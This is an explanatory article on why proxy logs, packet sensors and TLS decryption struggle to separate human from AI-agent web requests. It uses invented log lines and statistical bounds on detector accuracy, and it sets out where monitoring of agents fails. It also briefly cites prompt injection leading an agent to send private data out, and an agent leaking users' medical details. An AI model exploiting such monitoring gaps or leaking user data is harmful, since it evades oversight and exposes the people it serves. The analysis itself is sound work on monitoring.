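# Why network proxy logs and TLS inspection fail to distinguish human from AI-agent web activity

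## What a corporate network monitor records, and how AI agents browse

Many companies record the web traffic that leaves their networks so they can block dangerous sites, trace leaks of confidential data and check whether staff follow the rules on internet use. The main tool is the forward proxy, a server that relays outgoing web traffic and logs each connection. Some companies also run sensors that copy packets off the network, and some decrypt part of the traffic to read it.

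A request in such a log may come from a browsing agent, though readers tend to assume that a person made it, or at most a routine program such as a software updater. A browsing agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions in a web browser, such as opening pages, clicking on links and filling in forms. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) gives the example of a finance department's agent, which can log in to several billing platforms, fetch the invoices and reconcile them. A clerk would do the same job in the same browser with the same accounts. The initiator of a request is the person or agent whose decision caused it. The security company Akamai says that firewalls and similar tools have too little insight into the browser to tell a user's click from an agent's, but Akamai sells a browser extension meant to fill that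 gap, so its claim alone is not sufficient evidence.

### From click to log line

Suppose a clerk clicks a link to an invoice at portal.example.com, a supplier's billing site. Without a proxy, the browser asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server for the site's numerical address, then connects to that address directly. With a forward proxy, the order is different. According to *Proxy support in Chrome*, part of Chromium's documentation, Chrome picks the proxy before it looks up any name, and it leaves the lookup to the proxy if that is an ordinary HTTP proxy. The DNS query for the billing site then comes from the proxy's address, so the company's DNS logs won't show that the clerk's laptop looked up the site.

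The browser now sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which contains little more than a host and port number, here portal.example.com:443. If the proxy requires a login, the request also carries the clerk's credentials, and the log can then include a user name. According to Mozilla's *CONNECT request method*, the proxy then opens a connection to the site and relays data in both directions, without interpreting it, until the tunnel closes.

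The browser and the website use this tunnel to set up TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The browser's first message, the ClientHello, lists the encryption options it supports and repeats the host name in its Server Name Indication (SNI) field. The proxy and any sensor on the path can read the ClientHello, and monitoring software often reduces its contents to a TLS fingerprint, a short code that identifies the client software. Almost everything after the ClientHello is encrypted, so the proxy can count the bytes that pass through it but cannot read the address of the invoice page within the site, the clerk's cookies or the invoice itself.

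A new internet standard can also hide the SNI. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues specify a way for the browser to encrypt the real ClientHello and wrap it in an outer one with innocuous values. An observer can then tell which hosting provider the browser has contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. They caution that an unencrypted DNS query or the server's IP address may still reveal the site's name. The standard hides little from an HTTP proxy, because the browser has already named the host in its CONNECT request. A company that relies on passive sensors alone could lose much more of its view of which sites are visited.

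Clicks and log lines do not match one to one. A single page usually loads images, scripts and fonts from several hosts, each through its own tunnel, and an open page may keep fetching data while nobody touches it. One tunnel can also carry many requests. Jeffries (2016), in *What do the bytes and duration fields in squid log count* on the mailing list of the open-source proxy Squid, confirmed that Squid writes one CONNECT line for the whole life of a tunnel, with its total size and duration. A clerk who reads five invoices in one sitting may therefore leave a single line. Jeffries added that the traffic inside the tunnel may not even be HTTPS.

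### What the line contains

Commercial proxies can often write their logs in Squid's format. For Content Gateway, a corporate proxy, Forcepoint's *Squid logging formats* lists ten fields. In that format the clerk's visit might produce the following line (with invented values):

```
1796376600.412 48210 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 183442 CONNECT portal.example.com:443 mkeller DIRECT/203.0.113.9 -
```

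From left to right, the fields are the time in seconds since the start of 1970; the duration in milliseconds; the laptop's address; a result code; the number of bytes sent to the laptop; the method; the destination; the user name; the server the proxy contacted; and the content type, which stays empty because the proxy cannot read it. Forcepoint's *Squid format* defines the duration as the time from the client's connection to the last byte of the response, and the byte count as the size of the whole response, including headers.

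The log omits the bytes that the laptop *sent*, so companies worried about leaks have to add that figure themselves. Forcepoint's *Custom logging fields* lists the header length and body length of the client's request as optional fields. These definitions work best for requests that the proxy can read. A CONNECT request has no body, so an administrator needs to check where a given product counts the bytes sent through a tunnel, if it counts them at all. Some logs record even less, such as those in the Common Logfile Format, whose seven fields, listed in the Squid Web Cache wiki, do not include duration.

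With TLS inspection, the proxy decrypts the traffic, reads it and re-encrypts it before sending it on to the website. The same log fields then contain much more information, and new fields appear.

| What the log can hold | Encrypted tunnel | With TLS inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Time and duration | Once per tunnel | Once per request |
| User or device | Client address, user name | The same |
| Destination | Host and port | Full address of the page |
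| Method and status | CONNECT, and whether the tunnel opened | GET, POST and so on, and the website's response code |
| Bytes | Totals for the tunnel | Size of each request and response |
| Headers and cookies for the website | None | Readable |
| Text of pages, forms and uploads | None | Readable, if the company scans or stores it |

### Four vantage points

A passive sensor receives a copy of the packets and alters nothing. It usually has no user names, but it records the size and time of every packet, whereas the proxy's log gives one total per tunnel. Traffic analysis uses such recordings to infer facts from the size, timing, direction and destination of encrypted packets. The sensor can tell one laptop from another only if it sits between the laptops and the proxy, because beyond the proxy all of the company's traffic bears the proxy's address. Chrome can also encrypt its connection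 to the proxy, and according to the Chromium project, hostnames are then no longer readable between the laptop and the proxy.

The logging proxy produces lines like the one above. Without decrypting anything, Squid can also save the raw handshake of a new tunnel up to the end of the ClientHello, though only in certain configurations. A company that used this feature could pair a TLS fingerprint with a user name, which neither the standard log nor a passive sensor does.

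A decrypting proxy reads whole requests and responses, but it is outside the browser, so it cannot detect mouse movements unless a script in the page reports them over the network.

The destination website can observe its visitors in the most detail, because it reads every request they send it and can run a script in their browsers. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built such a site to study AI agents. Their server logged the IP address, time, TLS parameters and HTTP headers of each visit, while a script in the page recorded key presses, pointer movements, clicks and scrolls, sampling the pointer at most once every 16 milliseconds. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) did much the same on their own site and derived 50 measures of behaviour, including the pauses between key presses.

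An employer cannot simply adopt results from such a site. The employer's proxy covers an employee's visits to every website, not just one, but it records no page events of its own. If the employer decrypts the traffic, the TLS evidence available to the website also changes, because the website receives the proxy's ClientHello instead of the browser's.

### How a browsing agent works through a task

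The user gives the agent a goal, such as downloading the March invoices from all suppliers, and the agent works towards it in a loop. It observes the current page and sends its observations to the language model, which returns the next action, such as clicking "Billing". A tool carries out that action in the browser, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the job is complete. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools are wrappers around an automation library such as Playwright or around the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface developers use to inspect and control Chrome.

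Agents observe web pages in different ways. Some send the model screenshots, others send the page's underlying structure, and a few use the accessibility tree, a compact list of buttons, links and text fields that browsers also provide to screen readers for blind users. The method affects how the agent acts. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button further down the page, while one that reads the structure may select the same button without scrolling.

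Each turn of the loop can produce two streams of traffic. One is the requests to the billing site. The other is model-service traffic, in which the agent sends page text or screenshots to the servers that run its language model and receives instructions back. Which of these streams cross the company's network depends on where the browser runs.

### Three deployments

The arrangement closest to ordinary browsing puts the agent in the browser the employee already uses. Google did this with Chrome's auto browse, which it launched in January 2026 for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. The agent scrolls, clicks and types on the user's own device while the model runs in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). It can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is already signed in,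 and is limited to 20 tasks a day on the Pro plan and 200 on Ultra (Google, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*). McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on December 4 that Google had opened the feature to a cheaper plan in the United States and India. Companies can also turn it on by policy for eligible users of Workspace, Google's office suite.

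Browser extensions give other companies' agents a similar position. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that works in the user's existing Chrome profile on sites such as Salesforce and Gmail. During installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension access the page debugger and the data on all websites. The bot-detection firm CHEQ took apart Anthropic's Claude extension and found that it also controls Chrome through the debugger. The Claude extension can take commands from a separate Claude program on the same machine. CHEQ put its user count at roughly 500,000 in January 2026.

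A few companies, such as Perplexity with Comet, built whole browsers around an agent. OpenAI built Atlas, but its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the browser's last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reported that OpenAI had found it much harder to get people to change browsers than to add features to the browser they already had. The end of Atlas makes some of the research out of date, since Wang and colleagues tested it, as did Akamai, which finished its work before the announcement. It also moves OpenAI's users towards agents that run inside their everyday browser.

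Developers often prefer an automation framework, which starts and controls a separate browser. Browser Use, Skyvern and AutoGen are open-source examples that together cover the ways of observing a page. Browser Use parses the page's structure, Skyvern relies mainly on screenshots, and AutoGen's browsing component reads the accessibility tree. A framework can run on an employee's laptop or a company server, and the developer chooses the model. Kang and colleagues ran all three with the same OpenAI model. The separate browser doesn't have to share cookies or logins with the employee's own. The ChatGPT desktop app falls between a framework and an agent in Chrome. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, its browser runs inside the app on the user's computer but keeps its data separate from the user's Chrome profile.

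The agents described so far are local agents when they act through a browser on the user's own machine. A cloud agent's browser runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a current example, which is available on most paid plans. This browser has its own cookies and signed-in sessions, and it keeps working after the user closes the laptop. Its requests to the billing site come from the provider's servers and never cross the company's network. The company's proxy records only the employee's connection to ChatGPT, and not even that if the employee gave the order from a phone on a mobile network.

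Some products, such as Google's assistant Gemini Spark, can work either in the user's local Chrome or in a remote browser. Google says Spark may continue in the remote browser if the user shuts the laptop before the task is finished. The corporate network's log would then show only the part of the task done in local Chrome.

### Mixed sessions and two senses of "initiated"

A person and an agent can pass control back and forth within a single browser. Chrome users can press "Take over task" at any time, do some steps themselves and then give the task back. The agent may also ask them to take over for certain steps, such as creating an account or completing a payment. According to 9to5Google, users can visit other sites while auto browse works in the background, so requests from a person and an agent may leave the same laptop at almost the same time. CHEQ calls this a hybrid session, in which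 the IP address and session identifier stay constant while control of the inputs switches between person and agent. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare report such shifts on websites that use the company's services, for example when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. Labeling the whole session "human" or "agent" would be wrong for part of it, so the label has to apply to single requests, or at least to short stretches of activity.

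The initiator of even a single request can mean either whoever set the task or whoever chose the click. The clerk who asked for the March invoices set the task, and in Chrome the clerk also reviews the agent's plan and presses "Start Task", so in the first sense every request that follows is the clerk's. In the second sense, the same requests are the agent's, because the model picked the links and perhaps the sites as well. Conversely, when auto browse shops, it leaves the buy button to the user, so a human click completes a purchase that the agent put together.

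Research on detection generally defines agent activity by who chose the click, not by who set the task. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each of seven agents and classed them all as agent activity, although people had written the prompts. An employer may need either definition. To establish which employee is responsible for an upload, it has to find out who set the task. Prompt injection is a different case because the agent chooses the click while working on an employee's task, but the employee did not ask for the upload. A web page contains hidden instructions, and Google warns that an agent that reads them may send private information to an outside address.

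## What encrypted traffic can show about who started a request

Suppose a company wants to know whether a person or an agent chose the clicks, regardless of who set the task. A monitor that does not decrypt traffic can distinguish the two only if they differ in the host names, times, byte counts or ClientHello it records. Purchases are a hard case because anyone who buys a given product from a given shop has to pass through the same sites.

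### The same purchase twice

At ten in the morning the clerk, mkeller, orders printer toner from shop.example.com. The shop loads its pictures from a second host and hands the payment to a third. With invented values, the proxy's log of the purchase looks like this:

```
1796378600.871  70322 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 91206 CONNECT pay.example.org:443 mkeller DIRECT/192.0.2.55 -
1796378620.240 218905 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 2910336 CONNECT images.example.net:443 mkeller DIRECT/198.51.100.7 -
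1796378670.118 269764 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 1284410 CONNECT shop.example.com:443 mkeller DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
```

At eleven the clerk needs the same toner for another office and gives the job to a local agent in the same Chrome profile. The agent finds the product, fills the basket and enters the delivery address. (With auto browse, the clerk would still press the buy button.)

```
1796382231.406  66950 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 90871 CONNECT pay.example.org:443 mkeller DIRECT/192.0.2.55 -
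1796382246.019 244871 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 412880 CONNECT images.example.net:443 mkeller DIRECT/198.51.100.7 -
1796382291.552 291230 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 1279022 CONNECT shop.example.com:443 mkeller DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
1796382305.730 307412 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 64118 CONNECT assistant.example:443 mkeller DIRECT/192.0.2.80 -
```

The agent's purchase has one extra line in the log, for assistant.example, which stands for the servers that run the language model. The other three lines match the clerk's in most fields. The client address and user name are the same because the agent acts through the clerk's Chrome, which sends the proxy the clerk's credentials no matter who is clicking. The result code, method and content type are the same on every line because the proxy only relays bytes through each tunnel. The destinations, and therefore the server addresses, match because the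 task is the same.

The byte counts differ, and the gap is large for the picture host, which sent 2.9 megabytes during the clerk's purchase and 0.4 during the agent's. Chrome had cached most of the pictures an hour earlier, so it downloaded fewer the second time. If the agent had gone first, the clerk's count would have been the smaller one. An analyst who didn't know about the caching might take the small count as a sign of an agent that skips pictures.

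The remaining fields are time and duration. Squid writes a line when a tunnel closes, so subtracting the duration from the logged time gives the moment the tunnel opened. The clerk reached the payment site 130 seconds after opening the shop's site, and the agent took 164 seconds. The difference could come from the model's response times, a slow page or chance, and only measurements on many sessions can show how well such gaps distinguish people from agents. Duration alone is a weaker clue because a tunnel stays open after the last click until the browser or the server closes it.

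An open-ended task leaves more room for the clerk's and the agent's traffic to differ. Asked to find the cheapest toner, the clerk might try three shops and the agent twelve. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for a single query, in dense bursts. Few people browse like that, so an ordinary proxy log could well be enough to identify such an agent. This is evidence against any claim that logs can never reveal an agent, but it concerns programs built to gather many sources and has little bearing on an agent that orders toner from a named shop.

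Saving the ClientHello as well does not help a company tell whether a person or an agent started a request, because the same copy of Chrome sends it in both cases. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (Jarad and Bıçakcı, 2026) advocates using TLS fingerprints to catch malicious bots, but it describes the same limit. In its threat model, a JA4 fingerprint reliably exposes a script that uses Python's or curl's own TLS software, even if the script claims to be Chrome, but cannot expose a program that drives a real Chrome, because Chrome's own network code makes the connection.

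There is little evidence on whether Comet, a browser built around an agent, can be told apart from Chrome, and that evidence concerns values that a program reads inside the browser or in decrypted headers. Tamar Y (2026), in *Detecting Chrome vs Chromium-Based Browsers in Extensions (Comet, Atlas, etc)*, a thread on a developers' mailing list, wanted an extension to keep AI browsers away from sensitive sites. Comet gave the extension the same brand names as Chrome, including "Google Chrome", but it leaves out a copyright header that Chrome sends to Google's sites. Another developer, Cuyler Stuwe, objected that detecting the browser was the wrong approach, since Chrome has agent features of its own. The objection applies to the network too, because people also click links in Comet. A fingerprint unique to Comet would show that an employee uses it, but not whether the employee or the agent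 started a request.

### Separate and remote browsers

An automation framework makes the same purchase look different if a developer runs it on a company server under a service account:

```
1796385741.660  48113 10.0.9.31 TCP_TUNNEL/200 93440 CONNECT pay.example.org:443 svc-purchasing DIRECT/192.0.2.55 -
1796385742.015 139207 10.0.9.31 TCP_TUNNEL/200 2904718 CONNECT images.example.net:443 svc-purchasing DIRECT/198.51.100.7 -
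1796385742.020 140322 10.0.9.31 TCP_TUNNEL/200 1301965 CONNECT shop.example.com:443 svc-purchasing DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
1796385742.388 141950 10.0.9.31 TCP_TUNNEL/200 58302 CONNECT api.model.example:443 svc-purchasing DIRECT/192.0.2.91 -
```

The address belongs to a server, and the account doesn't belong to a person. The picture host sent the full 2.9 megabytes because the framework started a fresh browser with an empty cache. All four tunnels closed within a second of each other because the framework shut everything down when the job finished. The ClientHello may provide another clue. The browser's connections to the shop carry a Chromium fingerprint, but the framework usually calls the model from its own program, often written in Python, and that connection can carry a script's fingerprint.

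An analyst would be right to suspect automation here, but most of the evidence comes from the developer's setup. It would disappear if the developer ran the framework on the clerk's laptop, with the installed Chrome and the clerk's proxy login. Automation also does not imply AI. Companies have long used Playwright and similar tools to run fixed scripts, such as nightly tests of their own websites. A script that orders toner by the same steps each month would leave the first three lines without a language model.

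With a cloud agent, the log of the purchase shrinks to a single line:

```
1796389518.244 301877 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 71530 CONNECT assistant.example:443 mkeller DIRECT/192.0.2.80 -
```

The log has no entries for the shop, its picture host or the payment site because those requests never passed through the proxy, so no analysis of the log can classify them. The remaining line shows that mkeller used the assistant for about five minutes, and it would look much the same if the clerk had asked for help with a letter.

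### The best accuracy any detector can reach

Statistics has a precise measure for how far two kinds of record overlap, the total variation distance, or TV. Let a record be everything the monitor stores about one session. For each possible record x, write H(x) for the probability that a human session produces it and A(x) for the probability that an agent session does. Then

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − A(x)|,

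where the sum runs over all possible records. TV is 0 if people and agents produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record can come from both.

Suppose the company faces equal numbers of human and agent sessions. The best possible rule assigns each record to whichever class produces it more often. The rule is right with probability ½ Σ max(H(x), A(x)). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, so the sum simplifies to

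best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

Suppose 60% of agent sessions and 40% of human sessions last more than four minutes, and nothing else in the record differs. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2. The best rule is to label every session over four minutes as an agent's and every other session as a person's. This is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A better algorithm cannot beat this limit, because processing the record cannot raise TV. If a vendor's software turns log lines into a risk score, the software and any rule based on that score together form one rule applied to the original log lines, and the limit covers every such rule. Processing can lower TV, for example when a company keeps only hourly totals and discards the individual lines. TV can rise if the company adds a new measurement, such as a sensor that times every packet. The richer record has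 a TV at least as high as the proxy log's if it still includes the log lines.

The formula does not give the size of TV in practice, which depends on the agents, the staff and the tasks. It could be near 0 for the toner purchase and near 1 for an agent that visits a hundred domains in a burst. Real companies also don't have equal numbers of human and agent sessions. If agents accounted for 5% of sessions, a monitor that labeled everything human would be 95% accurate but would find no agents.

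The share of agent sessions that a detector flags can exceed the share of human sessions it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of traffic. This limit is more useful when the numbers of agent and human sessions are unequal. If agents make 50 of 1,000 sessions and TV is 0.2, a detector that catches 30% of the agent sessions must also flag at least 10% of the human ones. That makes 15 correct alarms and at least 95 false ones, so at most 14% of the alarms are correct.

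### How evidence accumulates over many sessions

A weak signal can still identify an initiator if it repeats. The measure suited to repetition is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC = Σ √(H(x) A(x)),

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. It sets limits on TV from both sides:

1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²).

If BC is 0.98 for one session, TV is at most √(1 − 0.9604), or about 0.199, and accuracy is at most about 60%.

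If the monitor collects 100 independent sessions from the same initiator, with human and agent initiators again equally likely, the sessions' coefficients multiply to give 0.98^100, or about 0.133, for the whole collection. TV is then at least 0.867, and the best rule is right at least 93% of the time.

| Sessions, all from one initiator | BC of the collection | Range for the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
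| 1 | 0.980 | 51% to 60% |
| 10 | 0.817 | 59% to 79% |
| 100 | 0.133 | 93% to 99.6% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 99% to nearly 100% |

An extreme case shows why. Suppose one agent session in 25 contains a connection that never occurs in human sessions, and the two kinds of session are otherwise identical. BC is again about 0.98. A single session rarely contains the connection, so the best possible accuracy from one session is only 52%. But an agent that runs 100 sessions has a 98% chance of making the connection at least once, which is enough to identify it as an agent.

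The calculation suits a machine or account used only by people or only by agents, such as the server behind svc-purchasing. It doesn't suit the clerk's laptop, which the clerk and the agent take turns using. If a coin toss decided who ran each session, the other 99 sessions would contain no information about the hundredth, and the limit for that session would stay at 60%. Pooling the log could then at best provide an estimate of how much of the laptop's activity comes from agents, without identifying which requests are theirs.

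It is also harder to tell whether a laptop runs an agent at all when a person uses the same laptop. If an agent runs a random one in ten sessions on some laptops, the other nine-tenths of their sessions are ordinary human ones. The coefficient for a single session, comparing these laptops with those used only by people, then rises to at least 0.998. After 100 sessions, the best accuracy in telling the two groups apart is at most 79%, compared with at least 93% when each laptop is used only by a person or only by an agent. Sessions in which control passes between a person and an agent partway through make the record even harder to interpret.

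It is also optimistic to assume that one employee's sessions are independent, because they all reflect the same job and habits. A clerk who works through invoices quickly and in strict order may look like an agent in every session, so observing more sessions would repeat the error rather than correct it. The company would also need to know the two distributions in advance, and they can shift whenever a vendor updates its agent.

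### What a connection to an AI service proves

The log line for assistant.example was the only clear difference between the two purchases made in the clerk's own browser. It is good evidence that the laptop used an AI service, but it does not show that the service caused the requests to the shop, because the browser also contacts that host when a person chats with the assistant in a sidebar. The clerk might open the shop's page, ask the sidebar which toner fits the office printer, read the answer and click. The browser would then send page text to the assistant, receive a reply and send a request to the shop, in the same order as when an agent is acting.

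The proxy log cannot show that order because it has only one line for the whole conversation. In the example, the conversation lasted 307 seconds and spanned the entire purchase, along with anything else the clerk did in other tabs. A packet sensor could match each burst of model-service traffic with the requests that follow it, but would have to rely on timing to tell an agent's steps from a reader's. The byte count in the standard log does not include the screenshots an agent may send to its model, because it covers only bytes sent to the laptop.

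A log line showing a connection to an AI assistant becomes weaker evidence of an agent as more employees use the assistant for chat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents run 50 of 1,000 sessions and contact the assistant in every one. If 2% of the 950 human sessions also contact it, that adds 19 sessions, and agents account for 72% of all sessions with such a connection. If 30% of the human sessions contact it, that adds 285, and the agents' share drops to 15%.

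A session with no model-service traffic probably came from a person or a fixed script, because a local agent whose model runs in the cloud cannot choose a click without contacting the model. This inference fails if the model runs on the company's own machines. For example, Jeong and colleagues mention GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that can use models served on the user's computer by a program called Ollama. When it does, it contacts websites but no AI provider. The monitor also needs a current list of the hosts that serve models, and the list is of little use if a provider serves its assistant from the same hosts as its other products.

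### How much of the host name remains visible

All of these inferences depend on knowing which sites a laptop contacts. A forward proxy gets this from CONNECT requests. Passive sensors and transparent proxies, which intercept traffic without any setting on the device, have to read the site's name from the traffic itself, and that has become harder over time. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that operators used to read the name in the server's certificate, which older versions of TLS sent unencrypted. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so operators switched to the SNI.

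Anyone who can copy the first packet of a connection over HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, can read the site's name in the SNI. HTTP/3's transport protocol, QUIC, encrypts even that packet, but the keys depend only on a connection ID, which the packet carries unencrypted, and a constant published in the standard. According to *Site names in QUIC connections and a report of forged-packet blocking* (2026), Chinese censorship equipment has decrypted these packets on a large scale since April 2024. A corporate sensor can use the same method.

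Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became an internet standard in March 2026, hides a site's name from passive sensors. The browser needs the hosting provider's public key, which it normally fetches from DNS. The outer ClientHello carries a public name that the provider chooses. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites, uses cloudflare-ech.com. The protection covers only sites that share a key and settings. Rescorla and colleagues point out that giving each site its own settings hides nothing, because an identifier for the settings remains readable.

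ECH needs encrypted DNS, such as DNS over HTTPS or DNS over TLS, because an ordinary DNS query would still reveal the hostname. The following combinations apply to traffic that does not go through a forward proxy.

| Laptop's settings | What a passive sensor can read |
|---|---|
| Plain DNS, no ECH | Site name in the DNS query and in the SNI |
| Encrypted DNS, no ECH | Site name in the SNI |
| Plain DNS, ECH | Site name in the DNS query |
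| Encrypted DNS, ECH | Provider's public name and the server's IP address |

In the last case, how much the IP address reveals depends on the hosting. Notebookcheck explains that an address that hundreds of sites share at a large provider reveals very little, but a small server with its own address is still easy to identify.

The most detailed adoption figures come from *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues. They scanned DNS records for 13.4 million domains and found in February 2025 that 8.2% offered ECH, 99.99% of those through Cloudflare. Firefox data for April to September 2025 showed that about one user in five made at least one ECH connection a day. But Firefox made only about 180 million connections a day with ECH, compared with more than 60 billion in which it sent only a decoy. Browsers send the decoy, a random value in the same format,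 when they have no key, so that the presence of the field does not reveal who is using ECH.

The third measurement by Hajda and colleagues matters most to a company with sensors. In July 2025 they used an automated Firefox with encrypted DNS to load the front pages of 150,778 domains that offered ECH. The first connection exposed a host name in 2.7% of cases. When they counted every connection to the same registered domain, the figure rose to 8.9%, often because a subdomain such as www or cdn lacked ECH. When they included all other hosts on the page, such as advertising and tracking hosts, 99.7% of page loads exposed at least one name. Those other names do not directly identify the site, and the researchers leave open whether an observer could work it out from them.

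These figures predate the final standard, but server support had changed little by April 2026, when *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) still named Cloudflare as the only provider supporting ECH. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most web servers, had just added ECH in version 4.0, which Ristić expected to take years to reach most systems. Phones are adopting ECH faster. Android 17 turns it on by default for apps built for that version if their networking library supports it. Before the launch, Google's Jigsaw unit sent requests through 740 internet providers in 202 countries and found almost no interference, according to Help Net Security's *Android 17 adds new protections against sneaky Wi-Fi tracking and web snooping* (2026).

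ECH can only make it harder to tell who started a request. It replaces a site's name with its provider's name, and processing the record in this way cannot raise TV. It can lower TV considerably for agents that stand out by their choice of sites. A research agent's hundred domains would partly merge into repeated connections to cloudflare-ech.com. The name of a model service hosted behind such a provider could disappear from the sensor's record in the same way. Jeong and colleagues assume in their analysis that neither ECH nor encrypted DNS is in use.

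Companies can prevent much of this on machines they manage. They can switch ECH off by policy, as Rescorla and colleagues describe. They can also force all devices to use the company's DNS server and delete the ECH keys from its answers, so browsers send an ordinary ClientHello. A forward proxy may unintentionally have a similar effect, because Chrome leaves DNS lookups to the proxy and so probably never obtains a key.

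These measures do not reach every device. Campling and colleagues, two of whom work for Broadcom, a seller of corporate proxies, warn of applications that offer no way to turn ECH off and of phones and laptops that employees own. An intercepting proxy is not a reliable fallback for those devices. Under the ECH standard, a browser falls back to an ordinary ClientHello only if it accepts the proxy's certificate for the provider's public name, and an employee's own phone would not normally trust a certificate issued by the company. The connection then fails, and the company has to choose between blocking the site's provider and letting the traffic through unidentified.

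## What TLS decryption adds, and what it still leaves out

If a company's proxy decrypts traffic, the company can read far more than host names and byte totals. But many of the newly readable fields come from the browser, which the clerk and a local agent share, so those fields may not help tell the two apart.

### Two connections in place of one

A browser normally sets up an encrypted connection only with a server that presents a certificate for the site's name from an authority the browser trusts. TLS inspection works by making the company one of those authorities. An administrator installs the company's root certificate on every laptop in advance. When the clerk then opens shop.example.com, the connection proceeds as follows:

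1. The browser sends the proxy a CONNECT request and a ClientHello, as before.
2. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the shop and checks the shop's real certificate.
3. The proxy creates a second certificate for shop.example.com and signs it with the company's key.
4. The browser finds the company's root certificate on its list, accepts the new certificate and sends its requests.
5. The proxy decrypts each request, logs or scans it, and encrypts it again for the shop.

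In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement on a single laptop to study ten AI assistants for Chrome. They added the certificate of mitmproxy, an open-source proxy, to Chrome's trusted roots, so Chrome raised no security warnings while they recorded requests, responses and cookies.

The shop now receives the proxy's ClientHello, but the User-Agent header inside the connection still names Chrome. The company loses no information, because its proxy still receives the browser's ClientHello.

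TLS decryption lets the company read whole requests, including uploaded files. This largely answers Akamai's argument that a firewall cannot tell a legitimate upload to the company's SharePoint from a theft if both use HTTPS. Decryption helps less in telling whether a clerk or an agent uploaded the file, because both send much the same request when they submit the same form with the same file.

### Headers, cookies and form contents

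During the clerk's toner purchase, the decrypted request for the product page might look like this (again with invented values, and with the User-Agent line shortened):

```
GET /toner/tn-24 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example.com
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) ... Chrome/150.0.0.0
Sec-CH-UA-Platform: "Windows"
Cookie: session=8f2c71
Referer: https://shop.example.com/search?q=tn-24
Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin
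Sec-Fetch-Mode: navigate
Sec-Fetch-Dest: document
Sec-Fetch-User: ?1
```

An hour later, the local agent's request for the same page could match it line for line.

The User-Agent header gives the browser's name and version, and the client hints, whose names begin with Sec-CH-UA, add details such as the operating system. These headers reveal some agents. Kang and colleagues found several whose headers named headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window. But that name depends on how the browser was launched, and an agent in the clerk's everyday Chrome would not normally send it. Wang and colleagues found that on a Mac, Claude, Atlas, Comet and Browser Use all reported the machine's actual platform, screen size and number of processor cores. Those values came from a script in the page rather than from headers, but they suggest that a local agent's platform hint will also describe the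 clerk's laptop.

Contradictions between headers are more useful. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, logged a request in which the User-Agent header was for Chrome on a Mac but the platform hint was Linux. A company could search its decrypted logs for such mismatches. But this request came from a cloud agent, so it would never have passed through an employer's proxy.

Cookies identify a browser's session with the shop, but a local agent that uses the clerk's browser profile sends the same cookies as the clerk. An agent with a separate profile, such as the one in the ChatGPT desktop app, would open a second session. The proxy could record two sessions for one account on one laptop, but people create the same pattern when they use two browsers or a private window.

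The Referer header gives the page that led to the request, though sites can have browsers shorten or omit it. An analyst can use the header to trace the route from the search results to the product page and the basket. A missing Referer may mean that an agent opened an address directly or that the clerk used a bookmark.

The text in forms and search boxes can be much more revealing. *SPILLage* (2026) describes a test of three commercial agents with ten shopping prompts full of personal details. Perplexity's Comet repeatedly pasted large parts of the user's conversation, including trauma history, medication and details of the user's employer, into other companies' search boxes. Few people would type their medical history into a shop's search box, so a company that saw this in decrypted traffic would have good reason to suspect an agent. But Brave's agent and Atlas passed on only what the task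 required. A company that relied on this clue would miss agents like these, and it would lose the clue if Perplexity fixed the fault.

### The header for user gestures

TLS decryption exposes the Sec-Fetch-User header, whose exact definition is narrower than http.dev's description of it. http.dev's *Sec-Fetch-User* presents it as a way for servers to tell clicks and form submissions from automated navigations.

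W3C's draft web standard *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025) defines four headers that help websites reject suspicious requests, such as a request for a bank transfer that comes from an image on another page. Sec-Fetch-Dest gives the kind of content the browser wants, such as a document or an image. Sec-Fetch-Mode gives the type of request, and Sec-Fetch-Site gives the relation between the site that started the request and the site receiving it. The browser sends the fourth header, Sec-Fetch-User, only if the request is a navigation that the browser has marked with "user activation". Its value is always ?1, for "true", and the browser omits the header in all other cases.

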